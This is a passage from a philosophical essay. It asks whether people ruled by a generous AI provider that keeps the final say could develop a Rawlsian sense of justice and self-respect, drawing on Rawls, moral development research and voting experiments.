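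This also explains why justice should take priority over other aims. The reasons based on pretence, affection and social union all come in degrees, so they are compatible with being just most of the time and cheating now and then. Weithman thinks Rawls added the Kantian argument to rule out such cheating. Rawls held that nobody can express their nature as free and equal by weighing justice against other desires, because the wish to be just is a wish to put justice first.

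Freeman asks why everyone should develop this capacity when nobody has to develop a capacity for dance or sport. On his reading, Rawls answers that people can live well without music, but someone who can't act on principles can't take responsibility for their actions or share in social life, and so will struggle to live any worthwhile life. This answer is weaker under the provider, which would pay such a person the same income as everyone else, protect them from their neighbours and find them something to do.

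We also need to know where the wish to express this nature comes from. In *Rawls, Humanity and the Concept of Expression*, Manolatos (2024) finds support in Rawls's text for two readings. The first is that all human beings have this wish by nature, although it may need the right kind of society to bring it out. The second, which Manolatos thinks fits Rawls's method better, is that being free and equal is an ideal that appeals to citizens of liberal democracies, who come to want it partly by seeing their fellow citizens live up to it.

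If the wish is part of human nature, Anna has it, at least latently, and her society frustrates it in one important respect. She can still express it through her actions. When she defended a sect she disliked, she acted on a principle that equals could accept, though nobody had treated her as a political equal.

If the wish is an ideal that people pick up from one another, she may never acquire it, because unlike her grandparents she has not seen people vote, argue and win. She is still more likely to acquire it under an AI than under a human ruling group, since she will at least see human beings treat one another as equals. Under a human ruling group, she would see every day that some people command and others don't.

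A provider that encouraged the wish would also go against Rawls's view that a social system must not "encourage propensities and aspirations that it is bound to repress and disappoint" (p. 474). In the standard case, schools would do this if they taught children to see themselves as free and equal citizens. So if a full sense of justice made people unhappy there, a provider that cared about their happiness would have a reason to stop them from developing one. It might, for instance, teach fairness among neighbours and leave out the history of the vote.

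### Self-respect without equal liberty

Rawls thinks self-respect is perhaps the most important primary good, something people want whatever else they want. People who have it believe their plan of life is worth carrying out and are confident that they can do so. In section 82 he argues that self-respect in a just society rests on having the same publicly acknowledged rights and liberties as everyone else. It should not rest on how a person's income compares with other people's, because one person's gain in rank would be another's loss.

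Rawls thinks that people who accepted less than equal liberty would be politically weaker, and that the basic structure would publicly mark them as inferior, which he calls "humiliating and destructive of self-esteem" (p. 477).

If a human group rules, all of this applies to Anna. Equal incomes would not help much, because the humiliation comes from rank, and the ruling group's children would grow up knowing they ranked above her.

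A person ruled by an AI is certainly in a weaker position, but it is less clear that she is humiliated. Rawls was thinking of ranks among people. Rule by an AI creates none, and few people feel humiliated because a crane is stronger than they are. Rawls also says that people compare themselves mainly with those close to them and mind much less about those who are socially distant.

Unlike a crane, the AI gives orders. Rawls also says that people want some control over the rules that govern their associations, either directly or through representatives. Anna could accept that the AI plans for floods better than she does and still mind that it never has to accept a refusal. How much she minded would probably depend on what she thought her exclusion meant. She could take it as a judgment on human skill at planning and not be bothered, but if she took it to mean that people's views about their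 own lives didn't count, it could damage her self-respect as badly as Rawls feared.

### Caste and real superiority

Rawls considers the objection that some unequal societies have protected people's self-respect quite well. In a feudal or caste system, people believe that nature or God has given everyone a station. They compare themselves only with others of their own rank, and every vocation can seem equally noble to God, so they might not feel humiliated.

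Rawls answers that a well-ordered society can't rely on false or unfounded beliefs (pp. 479–480). Its members know the general facts about society, including that institutions change and that people can shape them. Once people stop believing in a fixed natural order, they will tend to move towards equal liberty. But Rawls adds the condition "assuming here that this belief is not true". He could take for granted that the belief was false in the case of caste, but the provider really is more competent than its subjects.

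His answer therefore does not work against the belief that the provider governs better, but it does work against other beliefs that could easily develop alongside it. Anna's neighbours might come to think of the provider's rule as a fact of nature, like the weather. They would be right that they can't change it, but the provider could change it tomorrow, for example by letting the town make a binding decision about its own reservoir. The provider's rule is somebody's continuing decision, and people would have to overlook this to resign themselves to it as people in a caste order did.

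They might also wrongly infer that beings who govern less well matter less. A doctor's knowledge doesn't make the doctor's life worth more than the patient's. A provider that was honest about its abilities would also have to be honest that they don't make people matter less. It could truthfully tell people that it plans better than they do, that it chooses to keep the final say, and that their interests count as much as ever. Some people could probably keep their self-respect if told this, but they would also be more likely to ask why the provider chooses to keep the final say.

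An AI's real superiority at governing could even affect the principles of justice. Rawls concedes on page 480 that if established beliefs change, the principles it seems rational to accept may change too. People in the original position who knew that such an AI was possible might reconsider political liberty, though they would still have to weigh better government against the damage to self-respect. Rawls allowed restrictions on the basic liberties only where needed to create conditions in which everyone could eventually enjoy those liberties. That test would exclude permanent AI rule, though temporary rule might meet it.

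### Why Rawls changed his argument

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls wrote that this part of *A Theory of Justice*, its account of stability, was inconsistent with the rest of the theory and relied on an unrealistic idea of a well-ordered society. Free people come to hold different religions and philosophies, so he could not expect them all to share one view of what makes life good.

Freeman conjectures that the Kantian argument was the main problem. Even if it proved that justice and autonomy were good for everyone, many people would not believe it. A devout person might think that the moral law comes from God and that human beings should not aspire to autonomy. If such people kept hearing in the public culture that autonomy was their highest good, they might even turn against just institutions.

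Weithman thinks the argument from social union was weakened too. It assumes that people enjoy seeing others develop their powers freely. But some citizens find their neighbours' activities trivial, depraved or blasphemous, even when those activities are perfectly just. These citizens have less reason to value sharing in their society's collective life. Anna's town has the same problem, since hardly anyone there enjoys the sect's preaching.

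Chow argues that the theory was inconsistent even without this diversity. Rawls says that what is rational for people depends on what they would most want after informed reflection, and that rationality alone doesn't determine what they should want. Yet he also relies on everyone's wanting to express their nature as free and equal. The objection is convincing if Rawls was making a claim about every rational person. It is weaker if he was only predicting what people would want after growing up in a just society, but Anna did not grow up in one.

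### Agreement from different outlooks

Rawls replaced his earlier argument with the idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles, each for reasons found in their own outlook. They don't have to agree on why justice is good for them. A Christian might support equal liberty because God made everyone equal, and a utilitarian because it makes people happier.

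The provider's subjects could reach such an agreement about fair terms among neighbours, because most religions and moral philosophies contain some reason not to take other people's water. The sect and the rowing club could both support the ration, even if they agreed on nothing else.

But people also need to know that others accept the principles and will put them first. On Weithman's reading, as Boettcher reports it, citizens gain this assurance partly by arguing in public with reasons that people with other outlooks could accept. The provider's subjects have fewer occasions to do this, since they never have to persuade strangers in order to pass a law. The provider might publish accurate surveys of what everyone believed, but its subjects would then have to trust the provider about one another's beliefs.

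Boettcher finds Rawls's account circular, because public reasoning helps to create the consensus that is supposed to explain why citizens put political values first when they reason in public. In a democracy, public reasoning and consensus can perhaps develop together gradually, as people get used to sharing institutions and come to trust them. Subjects without a political role would find it harder to begin this process. Boettcher suggests that Rawls should have relied more directly on a duty of mutual respect between free and equal citizens. Anna and her neighbours could recognise a similar duty to one another without the vote.

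They might also agree to obey the provider without agreeing on what justice requires of it. Rawls noticed that people's wider beliefs are loose enough to adapt to the political principles they live under. Over several generations, religious believers might decide that God had sent the provider, and utilitarians that nothing else could produce so much happiness. Everyone would then support its rule for their own reasons, but this overlapping consensus would be on obedience unless they also agreed on standards that the provider could violate.

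Even an agreement on fair principles might not make justice part of each person's good. Song (2012), in *Rawls's Liberal Principle of Legitimacy*, draws on Freeman's concession that, even with the consensus, many people may value justice only as a means to other things. They would then compromise it when it got in their way. According to Song, if congruence is a real problem, *Political Liberalism* doesn't solve it, and if it isn't, Rawls had no need to change the theory because of it. Song thinks Rawls had by then moved on to a different problem, the legitimacy of the state.

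Freeman suggests that Rawls may have thought serious conflicts between justice and people's other aims would be too rare to threaten a just society. Such conflicts might also be rare under a generous provider, because people who have enough are seldom desperate. But the rare conflicts would matter more under a provider than in a just society, as they did when the provider cut off the sect.

### People for whom justice is not a good

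Rawls imagines a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls says that if this really is the man's nature, his good consists in counting grass. Under the provider he could give up the mathematics, since he would have an income anyway.

None of the four reasons would then apply strongly to him. He has no friends to deceive or hurt, he belongs to no social union, and he has no wish to express himself as anyone's equal. Few people are like this by nature, but the standard case could produce many who are partly like this. Someone who spent every day with AI companions and needed nothing from the neighbours might have little more reason than the grass counter to care about treating those neighbours on fair terms.

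Rawls accepts that even a well-ordered society may include people to whom we cannot truthfully recommend justice as good for them, and he says that "their nature is their misfortune" (p. 504). Attributing this to their nature seems too hasty in the standard case, where the provider's own arrangements might have left people with no use for justice. A provider could reduce the number of such people by leaving them some things that they could only do together.

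Rawls still thinks it fair to make such people comply, because they too benefit when everyone else is just. But he admits that if there are many of them, the forces that keep a society stable will be weaker, and penalties will have to play a much larger part. In the just society he describes, penalties mainly reassure people that others will comply, and officials seldom use them.

A provider with advanced AI could easily manage the extra policing, but it would find it harder to justify the penalties as Rawls does. He argues that people in the original position would agree to penalties, provided the system respects equal liberty and the rule of law. The standard case respects the rule of law but denies equal political liberty. People who chose their principles as equals could still accept a fine for draining a shared reservoir, and the grass counter would have no complaint if he had to pay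 it. But people choosing as equals would have no reason to accept a penalty for trying to gain the right to vote.

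## Studies of how children come to hold rules as their own

Rawls borrowed much of his account of moral growth from psychologists who watched and questioned children. In a footnote on page 404, he credits the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget with suggesting the contrast between the morality of authority and the stages that follow it. Some studies also compare people who helped make their rules with people who only had to follow them.

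### Piaget's marble players

For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget asked Swiss boys to teach him to play marbles, then asked them where the rules came from and whether a boy could change them. The younger boys thought their fathers or some other authority had laid down the rules, and that a new rule would be wrong even if everybody liked it. From the age of about ten, boys thought the players could change any rule if they all agreed.

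The younger boys considered the rules sacred but did not keep them. Each played more or less in his own way, often without noticing that his partner was playing differently. The older boys followed the rules much more carefully, although they saw them as theirs to change.

Piaget concluded that children begin with one-sided respect for adults and move towards mutual respect among equals. He thought that rules imposed by adults feel external to a small child, whether the rules are sensible or merely customary. Playing and arguing with other children changes this, because none of them can settle a dispute by rank.

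Piaget also noticed that boys gave up marbles in their early teens, so the twelve-year-olds had no older players left to defer to. Anna was in a similar position at the rowing club, but in public matters the AI will always have authority over her.

### Kohlberg's six stages

From the 1950s onwards, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's work. He gave 84 adolescent boys moral dilemmas. In the best known, a man has to decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Kohlberg was more interested in how the boys justified their answers than in what they decided, and he sorted their reasoning into six stages. The last column gives reasons that the gardener who finds an unmetered tap might have at each stage.

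| Stage | What makes an act right | A reason to leave the tap alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | "I'd be fined." |
| 2 | Serving one's interests through fair exchange | "If I take theirs, they'll take mine." |
| 3 | Living up to what people close to us expect | "My friends would be ashamed of me." |
| 4 | Doing one's duty and keeping society going | "Rationing would collapse if we all did this." |
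| 5 | Respecting basic rights and a freely made social contract | "The neighbours have a right to water, and we could all agree to share it like this." |
| 6 | Following principles that anyone could accept | "I'd want this rule whichever house I lived in." |

Rawls thought that his morality of association parallels Kohlberg's Stages 3 to 5. That seems to leave only Stage 6 for the morality of principles, an awkward result because hardly anyone reaches that stage. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, call even Stage 5 uncommon. Kohlberg illustrated the highest stages with public figures such as Socrates and Martin Luther King.

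In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. He found the first four stages in virtually every culture, and some principled reasoning in every complex society with an elaborate education system. Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981) noted that studies of traditional adults in small face-to-face communities had not found Stages 5 and 6, or anyone who reasoned mainly at Stage 4. John Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 75 more studies in 2007 and again found the earlier stages in many cultures. But they relied on a measure that stops at Stage 4, so their review can't show how often people go beyond it.

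Villagers who know everyone they deal with may have little use for a theory of institutions. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues distinguish "macromorality", which concerns the formal structure of society, from "micromorality", which concerns everyday dealings between people. They think theories like Kohlberg's are most useful for macromorality. Rawls's sense of justice needs both, and the provider's rule mainly threatens macromorality.

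Anna would have plenty of schooling, though, and we cannot tell from the cross-cultural results whether schooling or political participation does more for principled reasoning. Researchers also found such reasoning in Taiwan, which was under martial law until 1987. Taiwanese voters elected local officials in those years but could not remove the ruling party from national government. So some people evidently learn to reason from principles under rulers they cannot dismiss, at least where they have some local politics.

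These results all concern reasoning, whereas a sense of justice is a desire. Snarey and Samuelson report that people at higher stages tend to behave better, but many other things affect how they behave. A farmer who gives Stage 4 answers but never takes the neighbours' water has a better claim to a sense of justice than one who gives Stage 5 answers and takes it.

Kohlberg later distinguished heteronomous reasoners, who rely on authority and treat rules as fixed, from autonomous reasoners, who rely on cooperation among equals and treat rules as adaptable. This distinction comes closer to what we want to know about Anna. Both types occur at a range of stages, so someone can reason about society in a sophisticated way and still leave the judgment to whoever is in charge. This fits Rawls's idea of a developed morality of authority.

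The types also seem to predict disobedience. Kohlberg had moral interviews with 26 students who took part in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which a man in a white coat told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. None of the heteronomous students stopped, compared with 18 per cent of those the researchers could not clearly classify and 86 per cent of the autonomous ones. The students' stages made no difference to this pattern. With only 26 students, the percentages could easily be inaccurate, but the contrast is large. It suggests that a population could do well on a test of moral reasoning and still go along with the provider when it cuts off the sect.

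### Wrong even if the teacher allows it

Kohlberg thought that children under about six understand wrong behavior simply as behavior that gets punished. His student Elliot Turiel doubted this. From the 1970s, Turiel and colleagues told young children stories in which a child hit someone or stole something, and others in which a child wore pajamas to school or called the teacher by her first name. They then asked whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or at another school that had no rule against it.

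According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children could tell moral violations from conventional ones by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. They said that hitting would be wrong anywhere, whatever the teacher said, because it hurts, but that wearing pajamas was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Across 18 studies with 2,707 children, the difference in how they judged the two kinds of violation was moderate and grew with age. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, by their third birthday children often protest when one puppet destroys another's property, and show guilt over their own misbehavior.

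These findings count against a first stage of pure obedience. Rawls thought that small children had no concept of a justification, but a four-year-old who says that hitting is wrong even with permission has a reason that doesn't come from any authority. Rawls would have to admit that children judge for themselves earlier than he supposed, but he could keep his three laws, since they concern motives, and a child can know that hitting is wrong and do it anyway.

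This also suggests a different reading of Piaget's results. The rules of marbles are conventions, so a boy who thinks nobody can change them may still know that his father couldn't make it right to hit someone.

The finding improves Anna's prospects of developing a sense of justice. She can begin to judge the provider's authority before she outgrows it, because she starts with some judgments that no authority can overrule. She may also judge how the provider uses its power. The psychologist Charles Helwig found remarkably little cultural variation in how children's moral reasoning develops, and Science News' *Morality Play* describes children judging whether their parents' punishments are fair and whether they work.

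It is less clear how far these early judgments reach. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt objected that people outside the West treat many more kinds of acts as moral matters than Turiel's definition allows. Justice is also mostly about sharing things out, and children seem less sure about sharing than about hitting. In one experiment, American six- and eight-year-olds rated unfairness as worse than a breach of convention but less serious than harm. However, *Moral Reasoning Enables Developmental and Societal Change* reports that even young children try to balance equality, merit and need when asked to divide things up.

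A child may find it harder to question political power than an unfair share. The provider deciding where the river path goes may seem to her much like the teacher deciding when everyone lines up. Both look like conventions, which the person in charge can change. Anna could grow up certain that the provider must not hurt people, and see nothing wrong with its always having the last word.

### Schools that governed themselves

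Kohlberg at first wanted teachers to help children reason without preaching at them. By the late 1970s he thought teachers should openly argue for particular values, provided students helped make the rules. This view rested on the idea that students learn morality from how their school is run, whatever they are taught in class.

Kohlberg had started to test the idea in 1974, when he helped found the Cluster School, a small alternative high school in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Students and teachers each had one vote at a weekly meeting that decided all major issues. The day before, the students split into five equal groups, each with one of the five teachers, to argue over the agenda. Teachers pressed for what they thought was fair, but the students could outvote them. Kohlberg called this a "just community", and other schools copied it.

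Researchers compared three of these schools with the ordinary high schools they belonged to or ran alongside. Students in the just communities reasoned at a significantly higher stage on average. They were also more likely to value the school for its own sake and to expect one another to keep the rules they had agreed on. In follow-up interviews two and three years later, students at the Cluster School had gained about half a stage, which Snarey and Samuelson call smaller than expected but respectable.

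The comparison does not show that voting caused the gain. The researchers do not seem to have assigned students to schools at random, and teenagers who join a school with weekly meetings may already like arguing about fairness. The students also talked a great deal, which helps even without a vote. Moshe Blatt, one of Kohlberg's doctoral students, led weekly discussions of made-up dilemmas with eleven- and twelve-year-olds. Over a third advanced a stage in a year, but few in a control group did. A meta-analysis of 55 studies found moderate gains from dilemma discussions and smaller ones from other programmes.

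Ann Higgins concluded in a 1980 review that the most powerful programmes had people discuss real problems in their own group, with everyone having a say. That supports Mill's view that people learn from practice. But the students at the Cluster School could not vote out the city's school authorities. They had something close to local self-government under a provider, so their progress is better evidence that such self-government helps than that the power to remove a ruler does.

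Other studies suggest that people would learn less from a provider's good example than one might hope. In one experiment, high school students took an ethics class built around role models, a standard ethics class or an economics class with ethics mixed in. Students' reasoning and behavior improved in the two classes that discussed dilemmas, but not in the role-model class. Graduate students taught the role-model class, though, which may explain some of the difference. Ann Kruger had young girls discuss dilemmas either with another girl or with their mothers, and those who talked to another girl improved more. She thought the paired girls felt freer to consider several points of view because neither knew more or had more power. A provider that wanted people to think about justice might do better to let them argue with one another than to lead the discussion.

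### Prisons that governed themselves

Prisoners are in some ways closer to Anna than schoolchildren are, because they live under an authority they can't replace. In the early 1970s, Kohlberg's group set up a "just community" in a women's prison in Connecticut, where inmates and staff made the unit's rules together and dealt with people who broke them. Scharf, Kohlberg and Hickey explain in *Ideology and Correctional Intervention* (1981) that the approach aims to change an inmate's whole view of the world rather than condition particular behaviors.

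Another version, an open group home in Florida, took ten delinquent boys under seventeen, who met weekly to make and change the rules and talk through conflicts. Researchers compared them with young offenders in two units at a state hospital in Massachusetts, where staff expected correct behavior and handed out rewards and punishments. The boys in Florida made more moral progress. But the group was small, and the programmes differed in many ways besides who made the rules. For example, one of the hospital units was locked.

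Here too, discussion seems to help even when the participants have no power. At a men's prison in Ohio, 48 inmates took four hours of classes a week for eleven weeks. Two moral education courses improved their reasoning equally, while a course in social psychology did not improve it at all. *Moral Education Approach in Treating Adult Inmates* (Macphail, 1989) used random assignment, which makes its result more trustworthy. After seven months of moral education, two groups in a minimum-security prison scored significantly higher on moral judgment than the control group.

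So adults can still improve their moral reasoning while other people control most of their lives, though they may not act on it. Unlike Anna, who has nowhere to return to, most prisoners also expect to leave, and they will have some use for a better understanding of fairness when they do.

### Parents who give reasons

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman compared three ways parents discipline children: using force or threats, withdrawing affection, and explaining how the child's action affected someone else. In the research he reviewed, explanation was most consistently associated with children feeling guilty about what they had done and keeping rules when nobody was watching. Force and threats tended to be associated with less of both.

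Diana Baumrind, another American psychologist, looked at how much parents demanded as well as how warm they were. She found that the preschool children of permissive parents, who were affectionate but asked for little, had the least self-control. The children who did best had what she called authoritative parents, who were warm, set firm rules, gave reasons and listened to objections, but kept the final say.

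The effects appear modest. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 1,435 studies, Martin Pinquart found that children of authoritative parents had slightly fewer problems such as aggression and rule-breaking, while children of harsh or permissive parents had more. Difficult children also made their parents less warm. These studies measured behavior, and a child can behave well without having made the rules their own.

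How parents discuss moral problems with a child may matter more than how well the parents reason. Lawrence Walker and John Taylor studied families discussing dilemmas and found that children's moral reasoning progressed most when parents asked for the child's opinion, checked that they had understood it, and replied at a level slightly above the child's own. Problems from the child's life worked better than invented ones. An AI could do all of this without losing patience, and could probably judge the child's level better than most parents.

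On the face of it, this research favors the provider, which is generous, explains its rules and listens to complaints, and so resembles an authoritative parent more than a harsh one. The authoritative parents Baumrind studied did not give their children a veto, and the children still developed self-control. Her results on permissive parents suggest that the provider should ask something of people, as it does with the water ration, as well as pay them.

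But the parents in these studies were raising children who would one day manage without them. They explained rules partly so that the children could apply them in situations the parents would never see. The provider never hands over control in this way. A six-year-old who hears "because I say so, for now" is in a different position from a forty-year-old woman who hears it for the rest of her life. Research on children is therefore weak evidence of how she will respond, and even weaker evidence of how her great-grandchildren will.

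### Okin on the family

Susan Moller Okin thought Rawls was wrong to assume that the family is just. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), she argued that women in most families did far more of the unpaid work and often had less power over decisions. Children see this every day and, however much their parents love them, may learn that it is normal for one kind of person to serve another. Okin doubted that they would then grow up to treat everyone as an equal.

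According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, *A Theory of Justice* set aside justice within the family, and Rawls returned to the subject late in his career. In the early 1990s, he added a section on the family to *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*.

Benton (2023) argues in *The Complementary Relation Between the Right and the Good in Justice* that families and other associations must respect the same values of liberty and equality as a just state. Otherwise, Benton thinks, citizens would have a split moral personality and not respect one another as equals. The political theorist Nancy Rosenblum, by contrast, thinks that even illiberal associations can teach people the love and care that a liberal society needs.

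The standard case reverses Okin's problem, because the family may be just while the state is not. If Benton is right that people can't live by one set of values at home and another in public, Anna would be under strain. Either her fairness at home would make her question the provider, or the provider's example would make her more willing to accept unequal power at home. If Rosenblum is right, Anna can learn fairness at home whatever the state is like, but she might never think to apply it to the state.

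Some historical evidence supports Rosenblum. For generations, many men insisted on equality among citizens and ruled their wives at home, apparently without much discomfort. But the women who campaigned for the vote applied the men's principle of equality to the homes and laws the men had exempted, so the separation did not last everywhere.

Okin's argument relies on what children see at close range, which also gives Anna's family an advantage over the provider. Anna's son sees his parents take turns at the washing-up and argue about whose turn it is. He hears from the provider mainly when it announces something. He will probably learn more about fairness from the washing-up than from the announcements, and he can compare the two.

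## Experiments on imposed rules and on generous machines

The students in the just community schools may have differed from other students to begin with, and the same doubt applies to adults who make their own rules. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites a finding that farmers in South India were less likely to break irrigation rules they had made themselves. Making the rules may have made the farmers more willing to keep them, or perhaps only villages where people already trusted one another managed to agree on any rules.

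Which explanation is right matters for Anna, because she keeps to a water ration she had no part in choosing. If people follow a good rule less willingly when someone imposes it, a generous provider starts at a disadvantage. Experimenters can test this by randomly deciding whether people's choices count.

### A vote that a computer could overrule

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman recruited 276 students at Brown University and put them in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, a computer paired each student with another member of the group, and both decided whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, they earned 50 points each, and if both defected, they earned 40 each. If only one cooperated, that student got 10 points and the defector got 60. A student therefore earned more points by defecting, whatever the other person did, and by the tenth round only 7 per cent of students were cooperating.

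The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the defector's 60 points to 48. With the fine, students earn more by cooperating with someone who cooperates, but they still earn more by defecting against someone who defects. If *p* is the chance that the other person will cooperate, cooperating earns 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) points on average and defecting earns 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better only if *p* is above 30/32, or about 94 per cent. So the fine gives people who don't trust one another little reason to cooperate, unlike the penalties of Hobbes's sovereign, which are meant to deter everyone.

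After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to honour it. If it overrode the vote, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not exactly how the others had voted. The table shows how many cooperated in the next round.

| | Students who voted for the fine | Students who voted against it | All students |
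|---|---|---|---|
| The group chose the fine | 82% | 41% | 72% |
| The computer imposed the fine | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| The group rejected the fine | 24% | 15% | 18% |
| The computer withheld the fine | 24% | 4% | 15% |

The last column shows that 72 per cent of students cooperated when their group had chosen the fine and 50 per cent when the computer had imposed it. Part of the gap arises because people who wanted the fine tended to be more cooperative anyway, and they made up about three-quarters of the students in groups that chose it, compared with half in groups that had it imposed. The fair comparison is therefore between students who voted the same way. Among those who voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated when the group had chosen it and 58 per cent when the computer had imposed it. Among those who voted against it, how the fine came about made no difference in that round.

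Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that chose the fine than in groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of this difference to the fine itself, about a quarter to the group having chosen it, and the rest to differences in who was in each group. So an imposed fine still produced most of the increase in cooperation that a chosen one did.

The effect of choosing lasted through all ten remaining rounds for students who had voted for the fine. Opponents of the fine also became more cooperative in groups that had chosen it, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated. This looks a little like Rawls's second law, but the opponents' increase in cooperation wore off before the end.

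People also learn from a successful vote that others in their group wanted the fine and may intend to cooperate. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers ran more sessions with 148 new students. The computer nearly always overrode the vote, but some groups learned that at least two members had supported the fine. Of the supporters who knew this and had the fine imposed on them, 62.5 per cent cooperated, well below the 82 per cent in the groups that had chosen it. The researchers conclude that this information accounts for only about a fifth of the effect. This comparison is less secure than the original one, though, because it compares students tested in 2009 with students tested in 2006.

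The experiment has other weaknesses. Only 17 students voted against a fine that their group then chose. When the researchers compared only groups that had split evenly, choosing still seemed to help, but there were too few such groups to be sure. They also say it is unclear whether the result would apply to a whole nation.

### Whether the vote changes people or their expectations

Being overruled may annoy people, so the Brown experiment might partly measure resentment at losing a vote that should have counted. Anna would not feel this resentment because nobody has ever offered her a vote. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) raise this possibility in *The Democracy Effect* and propose a method that doesn't require the people under an imposed rule to vote. In the groups that chose the rule, it reweights supporters and opponents to match their shares among all voters. The adjusted figure shows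 how a typical mix of people behaves under a chosen rule.

Applied to the Brown data, the method gives a cooperation rate of 61 per cent under the chosen fine and 48 per cent under the imposed one. This 13-point gap is smaller than the raw difference but still significant. However, the students under the imposed fine had all voted and been overruled, so the method could not remove the effect of any resentment they felt.

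The researchers also ran a new experiment in which people under an imposed rule had never voted. They paid 216 students at the University of York to add up sets of two-digit numbers for twenty minutes, with the internet available as a distraction. Some groups of three voted on whether their members would get a flat £8 or 25 pence for each correct answer, and the computer chose for the others. Payment by results roughly doubled the students' output, but having chosen it did not make them work significantly harder. A simple comparison would have suggested that it did, because the people who voted for payment by results were the ones who did well under it.

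In York, each student's pay depended only on that student's own work, while students at Brown had to guess what others would do. *The Democracy Effect* suggests that this difference may explain the different results, since a vote may work partly by changing what people expect of one another. If that is right, the vote at Brown mostly helped people who were willing to cooperate but afraid of being cheated. Rawls's sense of justice is supposed to provide the same reassurance, but people can be reassured without caring about the rule.

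A provider could also reassure people by publishing how many of them keep to the water ration, or by fining those who don't. Anna could then be as confident in her neighbours as if they had all voted for the ration. But the Brown experiment suggests that voting does more than inform people about each other's plans, and Anna would still lack that additional effect.

### Rewards and punishments that groups chose for themselves

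*Choosing the carrot or the stick?* (Sutter, Haigner and Kocher 2008) found some larger differences, though its evidence is harder to interpret. The study tested 440 students at the University of Innsbruck in groups of four. In each of ten periods, every student got 20 units and decided how many to put into a common fund. Each unit in the fund returned 0.4 units to every member, so the group received 1.6 units while the contributor lost 0.6 overall.

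In some groups, members could only choose whether to contribute. In others, they could also pay to reward or punish one another after seeing what everyone had given. Each unit spent on a reward or punishment raised or lowered the recipient's earnings by one unit in the weak version and by three in the strong version. The experimenters chose the arrangement for 50 groups and let 60 others choose their own. Members of those 60 groups had to pay a small fee to vote, and the voters had to agree unanimously.

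Groups that chose weak punishment contributed an average of 16.1 units per person, compared with 8.8 in groups where the experimenters imposed it. They even contributed more than groups where the experimenters imposed strong punishment, which averaged 12.1. Choosing rewards also seemed to increase contributions, but by less, and the evidence was weaker. Groups that chose to have neither rewards nor punishments contributed no more than groups that had no choice.

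The result for punishment comes from only five groups, including one that got punishment by a random draw because none of its members paid to vote. Sutter and colleagues did not separate the effect of getting to choose from the effect of who chose, and people who agree unanimously to punish free riders are probably unusual. But a group's contributions did not depend on how many of its members had voted. About half the students did not vote, and from the second period on they contributed about as much as those who did.

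That fits Rawls's view that most citizens can safely stay out of politics if they have an equal right to take part, and it counts against the stronger form of Mill's argument from practice. But an experiment that lasts less than an hour gives people very little practice, so it is weak evidence about what they would learn from years of voting.

### How often the effect appears

*Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) reviews experiments of this kind. Many find that people cooperate more under rules they have chosen, but many others find no clear difference, and in a few, voting did harm. Markussen and Tyran conclude that the benefit is not general.

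Votes can do harm by creating losers. In one experiment that Markussen and Tyran describe, a vote on fining free riders made supporters of the fine more cooperative and the outvoted minority less cooperative by about as much, so there was no overall gain. A provider that imposes the water ration avoids this problem, because nobody in Anna's town has lost a vote to their neighbours, and people who dislike the ration can blame the provider.

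The review gives three reasons why a chosen rule might work better than an imposed one. The people who choose it may already be cooperative. Voting for it may signal that a person intends to cooperate, which encourages others to do the same. Having a say may also make people more willing to comply. The first reason doesn't help Anna, because it doesn't involve people changing. The second could help her in the way Rawls's second law describes. Only the third would show that people accept a rule more fully when they have a say in it.

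Signals work best in small groups. Markussen and Tyran report that voting helped much more in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, and that little is known about large electorates. This gives a provider another reason to leave local matters to people. Anna might learn something about each of the thirty members of the rowing club from a vote among them, but she would learn very little about any one person from a vote among ten million strangers.

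People's response to a rule also depends on who enforces it. In an experiment in Uganda that the review describes, people contributed more to a common fund when they had elected the monitor who could punish free riders than when the experimenters had appointed one at random. Both monitors had the same power to punish. A provider resembles the appointed monitor, except that it doesn't owe its position to luck. People who have seen it govern well for decades might respect it more than they would a stranger picked at random.

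Anna's position also differs from that of people who have just voted. Even in a democracy, most people live under rules that others chose before they were born. *Inherited Institutions* studies this with two generations of participants. The second inherits either a rule that earlier participants voted on or one that was imposed. The rule fined people who didn't contribute to a common fund. Its democratic origin did not by itself make it work better for the second generation, but an earlier vote to reject it may have made later participants less cooperative. If this holds more widely, a vote by Anna's grandparents to install the provider would not help her much, and she would need some say of her own.

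### Chinese students and workers under an imposed rule

*Cooperation and Authoritarian Values* (2013) is the most direct challenge to the idea that people prefer to keep their own rules. Vollan, Landmann and colleagues tested 150 students at a leading university in Beijing and 149 workers at a factory in Hubei province. They followed the design of a Swiss experiment in which people cooperated far more under a mild rule when they had voted for it than when it was imposed.

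Participants played in groups of three. Each had 10 units and could put any number into a common fund, which returned half a unit to every member for each unit contributed. The rule required everyone to contribute all 10 units, with a fine of 2 units for anyone who didn't. Contributing everything cost a person 5 units overall, more than the fine, so people who complied were not just avoiding a penalty. Each participant made decisions without the rule, with the rule imposed, and with a vote on the rule.

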